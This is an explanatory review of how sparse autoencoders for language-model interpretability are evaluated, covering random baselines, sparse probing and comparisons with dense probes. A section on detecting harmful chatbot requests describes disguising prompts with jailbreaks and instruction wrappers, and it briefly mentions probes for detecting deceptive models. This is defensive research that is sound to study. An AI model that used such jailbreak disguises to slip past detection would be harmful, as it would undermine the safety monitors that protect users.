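1. For each latent, it generates a fake copy, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the program creates them without looking at the labels.
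2. It fits one logistic regression with an $L_1$ penalty on all the real and fake latents together.
3. It subtracts the size of each fake latent's weight from the size of the real one's: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. It finds the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the condition below, and keeps the latents with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

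A latent that adds no information about the label is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. He kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activity, because the method has to estimate all the correlations between them. With $q$ = 0.1, the method selected 129 of these. At most 11 latents can have had equally large negative values, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 but (1 + 12)/129 is just over 0.1.

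The guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the latents were normally distributed. Latents are often exactly zero, so a normal distribution describes them poorly, and the true false discovery rate could exceed 10 percent. The reported classification accuracy of 77.4 percent was measured only on the training data.

He also concludes that the other 75 percent of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow. The method tests whether a latent adds information *given the other latents*, so it can reject a latent that detects sentiment well but duplicates another. It can also miss weak but real effects.

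Knockoffs would not solve the problem of random dictionaries. A random latent that responds differently to French and English carries real information about the language, so a sound test should select it. Researchers need to compare the dictionary with a random encoder to show that the information comes from a learned feature.

### SAEs with one part frozen

Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while holding part of each one at or near random values. They built three kinds of baseline:

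- With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE, including the encoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but the program keeps each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point, or an angle of about 37 degrees.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the templates are random and never change. Training still adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.

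After 5 percent of the steps in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved. This observation led to the soft-frozen version, because the team suspected that SAEs might reconstruct well by slightly adjusting random directions, without discovering new ones.

They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, each with its baselines, on activations from 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The table gives top-k accuracy at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns average the results across both architectures and all three layers.

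| SAE | BatchTopK, Gemma layer 12, k = 1 | Same, k = 5 | All six, k = 1 | All six, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.768 | 0.875 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.805 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.790 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.682 | 0.775 |

All the baselines in the table started from directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. The team also tried drawing them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which raised the frozen decoder's first score to 0.692. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs in sparse probing (0.69 vs 0.72) is based on this score. Its figure for causal editing comes from a different baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.728 on RAVEL against 0.720 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder that did best on probing scored 0.554 on RAVEL,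 so in this comparison no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on both probing and causal editing.

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues obtained 0.65 at $k$ = 1 from single entries of the raw activation. Choosing from only 2,304 entries worked about as well as choosing from 73,728 latents with random templates. In the calculation above, that increase in size adds only about three percentage points. Most of the random latents' score probably comes from information that is already easy to read from the activation. Varying the width of a random dictionary would test this directly.

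#### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues calculated a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any latent in the soft-frozen decoder could reach a given feature's direction. They therefore argued that the baseline can't have learned the model's features.

But a latent needn't align fully with a feature to learn something about it. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature's direction perpendicular to it. The latent may move to

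$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of learning. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still permits a similarity of 0.31. With that limit, top-1 accuracy on Gemma layer 12 was 0.637, against 0.659 with the looser one. The encoder has no such limit in either case, and only the encoder affects the probe.

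### Do the two studies disagree?

Chanin found a clear gap between trained and random SAEs, while Korznikov and colleagues reported a near tie. The results differ mainly because of which parts Korznikov and colleagues trained. The probe uses the encoder's output, not the decoder, and in their frozen-decoder SAE the encoder was still trained on 500 million tokens. For probing, only their frozen-encoder SAE resembles Chanin's random one.

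The results agree well on that comparison. At $k$ = 5 on Gemma layer 12, the frozen encoder scored 0.118 below the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.096 below the trained JumpReLU SAE. The gap in Chanin's table is 0.114. The agreement is only approximate because the sets of tasks differ. The near tie in the abstract was at $k$ = 1, where the trained SAEs have a smaller advantage.

The statistics in the appendix of *Sanity Checks* are also less dramatic than its abstract. At $k$ = 1, the trained SAE scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons, including 11 of the 12 with a frozen encoder. Where the difference wasn't significant, three seeds aren't enough to show that the scores match. For the pair of scores in the abstract, the data are compatible with the trained SAE scoring anywhere from 0.02 lower to 0.08 higher.

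Percentages of total accuracy can make the gaps look even smaller, because the total includes the 0.5 that any SAE would get by guessing. Korznikov and colleagues report that the best baseline for BatchTopK on Gemma layer 12 was 6 percent below the trained SAE at $k$ = 5 (0.797 against 0.849). As a share of the accuracy above guessing, the loss is 15 percent, and for the frozen encoder it is 34 percent.

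*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has drawn little other published response. The comments on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, contain automated messages and the team's own summary, which describes SAEs as "barely better than random baselines". Chanin cites the paper as reporting that random baselines match trained SAEs, without mentioning that his own random SAE did much worse. The clearest change of position came from the team, which concluded in its first abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised abstract concludes only that current metrics can't establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

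### Trained SAEs that miss the true features

The first abstract also stated that SAEs recover only 9 percent of true features on synthetic data, but this isn't true of TopK SAEs.

Each synthetic activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, all with random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so in principle they had room for every feature. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as found if its closest latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all features fired equally often, a BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. A TopK SAE found 99.9 percent. When some features fired far more often than others, TopK found 43 percent, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

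This was a harder problem than the one in Chanin's audit. Twenty features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions produce interference of about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, along any direction, so a feature's signal is about twice the interference. In SynthSAEBench-16k it is four or five times the interference. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because TopK solved the version with equal rates almost perfectly.

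When Korznikov and colleagues trained the same architectures on SynthSAEBench, TopK again did best and Matryoshka worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions. The scores aren't directly comparable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over the true features, which lowers the score when an SAE has too few latents to represent them all, while GT-MCC averages over the latents. Different training settings may also have contributed to the disagreement.

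None of these synthetic experiments included a probe. Running the single-feature tasks on the BatchTopK SAE that found 3 of 3,200 features would test sparse probing directly. If top-1 accuracy were high on features the SAE had missed, the score would fail at its main purpose.

### Which baselines a score needs

The most important baseline for sparse probing is a random encoder with the same number of latents and the same L0 as the trained SAE, tested on the same tasks with the same $k$. It needs no training, and Chanin estimates that one evaluation takes 20 to 40 minutes on an H100. Giving each latent its own threshold could make his version slightly stronger, since the trained SAE's thresholds range from 2.59 to 16.76.

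Matching L0 matters because a latent that fires on more tokens gives the probe a less noisy average. This could help explain why ReLU SAEs with hundreds of active latents did so well on Gemma-2-2B. If random encoders gained as much from a higher L0, the ReLU SAEs' lead would be weak evidence that their features are better.

Scores for single entries of the raw activation show whether the SAE's features improve on them, and a dense probe shows how much of the concept is readable at all. Reconstruction error should be reported too, because an SAE with a useless decoder can still score well on probing.

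Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using several seeds where possible, and judging each metric separately. Each baseline takes about 12 hours to train on an A100 GPU. For a claim based on sparse probing, the frozen encoder is the one to train first, because it randomises the part of the SAE that the probe uses. The frozen decoders are more relevant to claims about the learned directions.

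A random baseline also makes it easier to judge the size of an improvement. In Chanin's reduced test, training raised accuracy from 0.744 to 0.858, a gain of 0.114. A new SAE that scored 0.870 would increase that gain by about a tenth, if the 0.012 difference held up across seeds.

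## Does a high score show that the features are useful?

Most of the comparisons so far have been between one SAE and another, or between an SAE and a damaged copy of it. Of the metrics Chanin tested, he found sae-probes the most reliable for these comparisons. The highest-scoring SAE can still be poor, though. If two SAEs score 0.80 and 0.85 and a dense probe scores 0.95, the second SAE is better than the first, but the dense probe is still the better choice for anyone who needs a classifier.

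To tell whether SAEs are useful, researchers have to compare them with the best method that doesn't use them. Two teams published such comparisons in 2025, and both found that dense probes did better. The results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda were on both teams.

### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

The 113 tasks in sae-probes come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and three colleagues looked for situations where an SAE helps a probe. They expected dense probes to perform better when labelled data are plentiful, since an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would outperform dense probes when the data are scarce or misleading.

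The tasks include whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and the team repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe used only the activation at the last token of the text.

For the SAE probes, the team used dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, and fitted logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference. They chose the highest L0 available at each width, because a preliminary run had shown that this gave better probes. That run used test data, which slightly favours the SAEs. Their opponents were five ordinary methods applied to the activation:

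- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network.

The team measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the probe's threshold doesn't affect it.

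The team then imagined a practitioner who trains every method available, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data, and uses it on new data. They called the set of methods a "quiver of arrows" and measured how the test AUC changed when they added SAE probes to it. These invented scores show how an extra method can make things worse:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
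| Neural network | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.89. With it, they pick the SAE probe and get 0.87, so the SAE's contribution is −0.02. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Kantamneni and Engels, describes how SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets early in the project, but the wins came from picking methods by their test scores. When the team picked by validation scores, they could no longer tell in advance which method would win.

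With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The average is not very sensitive here, because the choice didn't change on the other 99 tasks. Even a gain of 0.01 on each of the 14 would have raised it by only about 0.001. Adding several SAE probes also gives them several chances to do well on the validation data by luck. But when the team compared SAE probes directly with the baselines, the SAE probes did worse on average in every condition.

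### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5 to 95 percent | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
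| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so they are a bad guide for choosing a method. Validation scores also don't help much when training data are very scarce, since many methods get a perfect score. The program broke these ties in favour of the SAE probes, so the practitioner mostly used SAE probes at the smallest sample sizes, but they still gave no advantage.

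There is less evidence on covariate shift, with eight tasks and 300 test examples each. In three tasks, the team translated the prompts into another language. In three others, they altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and the last two used harder versions of existing language tests.

One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.999 on English prompts but only 0.640 on French ones. Across translations of the phrase, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and didn't fire at all on the French. It would score almost perfectly on any English benchmark, and a user who wanted a latent for the concept rather than the English words couldn't tell from that score that this one was unsuitable.

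They also tested whether the SAE probes had failed because they included irrelevant latents. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the eight chosen latents by relevance, based on their descriptions, and the team dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a second task, but apparently lowered it by 0.077 for a third. (The paper prints the third change as an increase, but its conclusion that the task needs all eight latents implies a decrease.) The gains are small compared with the fall from 0.999 to 0.640. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. The latent that o1 ranked last for "living room", supposedly about laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French prompts than the one it ranked first.

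Across eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Wrong labels and shortcuts

Some of the 113 tasks have faults that affect what a score means. One uses CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, with an AUC of 0.76. Many of its apparent false positives were sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

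Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority disagreed with CoLA's label on 25 percent. If they were right, a perfect detector of bad grammar would have an accuracy of only 0.75 on the original labels. (The people who built CoLA had found 13 percent disagreement among human judges, which would put the limit at 0.87.)

On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression trained on CoLA's labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same as the regression's, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The latent was most useful on the mislabelled sentences, where the benchmark counted its correct answers as mistakes.

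High scores can mislead too. A latent described as responding to mathematical or programming notation scored about 0.99 on all three news-topic tasks. It also scored 1.000 on a task of identifying short texts, and the team concluded that it was detecting text length. Another latent, which fires mainly on punctuation, had an AUC of 0.82 at distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Such latents raise a dictionary's sparse probing score, although neither of these would help anyone sort news by topic or recognise ChatGPT's writing elsewhere.

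### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one task with an obvious practical use, detecting when a user is asking a chatbot to help cause harm. They wanted a probe that would still work on kinds of prompt that weren't in its training data, and they thought a sparse probe would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts intended to trick a model into complying. They also wrapped harmful-looking text in harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. The test data used new sources, new jailbreaks and new wrappers:

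| | Training and validation | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench, prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Harmless wrappers | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals, find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

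Dense probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on between 5 and 20 latents were nearly perfect on data like those they had trained on, but clearly worse than the dense probe on the shifted test. The team had predicted the opposite. Since the Gemma Scope SAEs had not trained on real chatbot conversations, the team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap with the dense probe.

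The dense probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAEs fall short but not that they have a meaningful advantage. Smith and colleagues did not need an advantage to be encouraged. They would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had come close to that score while working in a different way.

They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. In the table, each number is how far the AUC fell below that of a dense probe on the original activation:

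| SAE | Training | Test on similar data | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the shifted test, the dense probe on the original activation ranks about one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order. With the Gemma Scope reconstruction, the error rate rises to about one in twenty. The SAE lost information that made little difference on familiar prompts but mattered a lot on new ones.

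The dense probe succeeded partly because the SAE helped reveal a flaw in the data. When Smith and colleagues inspected the latents that best separated their first datasets, they found one for question marks and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They might not have noticed this without the SAE. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes.

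They announced that they would make research on improving SAEs a lower priority. The probing result was only part of the reason. Other groups had reported negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering their output, and SAEs had known faults such as absorption. They still planned to use SAEs as one tool among several and thought research into why SAEs fail was worthwhile, but they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Their next projects included comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive.

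### Would a perfect dictionary win?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than how good the SAE is. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into understandable latents, he said, sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones.

An invented example supports him. Suppose a model has ten separate features for kinds of harmful request, such as violence, drugs and fraud, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each. Every harmful prompt contains one of them and harmless prompts contain none. Five of the kinds make up 95 percent of the harmful prompts in training but only half in the shifted test:

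| Probe | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| The five commonest latents | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| All ten latents | 1 | 1 |

With 2,000 harmful training prompts, 100 would involve the rarer kinds, so a dense probe could probably learn them too. A perfect dictionary would then produce the pattern that Smith and colleagues found, in which sparse probes are almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than dense probes on new ones.

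Nanda replied that he would have been content if the SAE probes had been only slightly worse. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, either because they were bad SAEs or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. But Marks's argument allows for the second possibility, which would not be a flaw in the SAEs. Smith and colleagues concede much of this, writing that they had become less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on shifted data.

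Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions, though. Those probes were dense, and a perfect decomposition would have lost nothing, so the shortfall of 0.048 is evidence against these particular SAEs. Marks agrees that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs specifically.

Demian Till made a related criticism of the study with 113 tasks in a comment on the team's post. The team took all its Gemma-2-9B activations from layer 20, chosen because the baselines did best there. A concept might be a single feature at layer 12 and a blend of many at layer 20, where a dense probe can still combine dozens of weak clues but a sparse probe can't. Till suggested making every method available at a range of layers. A reply, apparently from the team, accepted that using a single layer somewhat favours the baselines but doubted that it made a big difference, though nobody in the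 exchange had tested this.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggested testing this on models whose features are known. Chanin's perfect oracle would make that test possible. One could train sparse probes on the oracle's latents and dense probes on the same synthetic activations, then measure how much a perfect dictionary helps as the number of training examples decreases. If it helped very little, requiring any SAE to beat dense probes would be unreasonable.

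The encoder may cause some of the trouble. An SAE's encoder computes every latent in a single pass, using weights it learned in training. Classical sparse coding instead searches separately, for each activation, for the latent values that minimise the sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. A standard SAE minimises the same sum in training.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi, Camacho and colleagues (2026) found that this slower method recovered the underlying factors almost equally well on familiar and unfamiliar data. It substantially improved results on unfamiliar data even when the dictionary came from an SAE. A k-sparse probe uses the encoder's output, so a low score on unfamiliar data may reflect a poor encoder even if the dictionary is reasonable. Repeating the harmful-intent test with latents computed by the slower method would show whether the encoder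 explains DeepMind's result.

### Cases where SAEs came out ahead

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons and found that SAE latents did slightly better than the baseline. Their SAE classifier used the maximum of each latent over all the tokens of a text, so it could detect a clue anywhere in the text. The baseline did the same with each entry of the activation. This baseline is weak because single entries of an activation need not mean anything, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling them in this way worked poorly.

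They built a stronger one that learns which tokens to attend to. With $x_t$ as the activation at token $t$, it computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v^\top x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^\top x_s}}$$

where the vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets and $v$ is an ordinary dense probe. Against a baseline that used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of tasks without pooling and 19.6 percent with it. Once both sides could choose between pooled and last-token probes, the SAE's share fell to 8.7 percent.

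Those percentages represent very few tasks. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but its results list only 46, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of them. These are four of the 46, with the best of six SAE probes in the middle column:

| Task | Last-token logistic regression | Best SAE probe | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
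| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Two sentences are logically unrelated | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

SAE probes score higher than the last-token baseline on the first three tasks, but on two of them most of the gain comes from using the whole text, which a dense probe can also do. Choosing the best of six SAE probes by test score also inflates the SAE result.

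Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-relevant datasets. They also pooled over tokens, used every latent in the dictionary, and set each latent to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their baselines used a single token, so the comparison has the same weakness. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they applied the threshold in their own pooled experiment.

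Two other cases used latents to change what a model does. In one, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), at Tilde Research, tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. With little labelled data, switching off SAE latents worked better than the alternatives they tried. Smith and colleagues consider this a somewhat niche success, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

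The other case is SHIFT, a method from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. A classifier that guesses professions from biographies may rely on gender, because nearly all the nurses in its training data are women and nearly all the professors are men. A person looks at what the classifier's latents respond to and removes the ones related to gender. This needs no examples of male nurses or female professors, which is why Marks regards it as a fairer test of SAEs than sparse probing. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but maintains that SHIFT could still help where no such trick exists. SAEBench's Spurious Correlation Removal score is modelled on SHIFT, but it is one of the two metrics that Chanin advises researchers not to use.

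Other tests of generalisation have given SAEs mixed or poor results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether a model recognises that a question has an answer. Dense probes beat SAE latents on familiar kinds of question, and the latents transferred inconsistently to new kinds. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, also found that dense probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

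### Discovering concepts that nobody has labelled

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for this record. In the tasks where SAEs had lost, the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect or control it. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to tasks where the goal is to discover the concept.

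Besides the 113 tasks, their main example of a negative result is a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Four methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than raising the value of a latent for making a model's replies include a concept.

Movva and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to look for ideas about why some news headlines get more attention than others. They trained it on numerical representations of the headlines, selected some of its latents, and had a language model describe them. The latents included ones for protests, "how to" instructions and economic inequality. Nobody had to think of these topics first, whereas a dense probe needs labelled examples of a topic before it can detect it.

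Peng and colleagues also suggest that SAEs do badly on known concepts because the reconstruction contains less information than the activation. It does contain less, but this didn't guarantee poor results, since a representation with less information can still make a better classifier if what it discards is mostly distracting. Researchers tested SAEs on scarce and noisy data in the hope of seeing this benefit, but they didn't find it.

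The division between the two kinds of task is less clear than Peng and colleagues first claimed. The regular-expression result is a success on a known concept, while the SAE's advantage partly disappeared in finding faults in a dataset, which is a discovery task. After latents had revealed the full stops in the ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and Engels applied an ordinary logistic regression to 2.8 million tokens of general text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have drawn the same conclusion without an SAE. Marks similarly reports that, in an exercise where teams investigated a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using an SAE.

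The logistic regression baseline gives one direction, which blends everything that separates the two classes, while an SAE gives a list of latents to inspect separately. Kantamneni and Engels expect that their baseline could miss the accidental pattern if it were only the second or third most important difference between the classes, but they didn't test such a case.

Peng and colleagues later softened their wording in the ICML conference version, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. The title drops "not to act on known concepts", and the abstract no longer calls the separation between positive and negative results clean.

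Sparse probing can't directly measure how well a dictionary discovers new features, because every task starts from a label that someone already had. A dictionary could contain thousands of latents for real features that nobody has named, and none would affect its score.

### Which disagreements are about the word "useful"

The punctuation latent has an AUC of 0.82, but whether it is useful depends on the purpose. It is the most useful latent in the dictionary for finding out what is wrong with the dataset, but it is a poor way to recognise ChatGPT's writing because it will stop working as soon as the punctuation changes.

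Much of the argument over the 2025 results is about what they imply for SAEs, rather than whether they are correct. The apparent team member who replied to Till agreed that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, but had hoped that SAEs would be useful more broadly. Marks and Nanda disagree about what DeepMind's experiment shows about dictionaries, but neither disputes that dense probes were the better detectors. Peng and colleagues also do not dispute the scores on the 113 tasks.

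Features can also be useful because they are convenient. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that dataset faults were considerably easier to find with latents, because the website Neuronpedia already has descriptions of the latents, though a baseline could find the same faults. They suggest a benchmark that gives people a short time to do many such investigations. An SAE could do best on this benchmark even if it had a lower AUC than the baselines in every comparison, though the resources used to train it would also have to be counted.

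Other people want an SAE to reveal the model's own concepts, whether or not those match human ones. A commenter on DeepMind's post imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent that has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's labels. If the concept and the labels are each positive for half the prompts, they agree on 99 percent of them. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would be marked wrong on 1 percent of familiar prompts, and possibly on many more unfamiliar ones. The commenter proposed using latents to predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would test how well the dictionary matches the model rather than the human labels used in sparse probing.

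Some of the disagreements would remain even if everyone meant the same thing by "useful". Experiments are needed to find out whether another layer would help sparse probes, whether a better encoder would recover the lost performance, and whether SAEs find hidden patterns that simpler searches miss.
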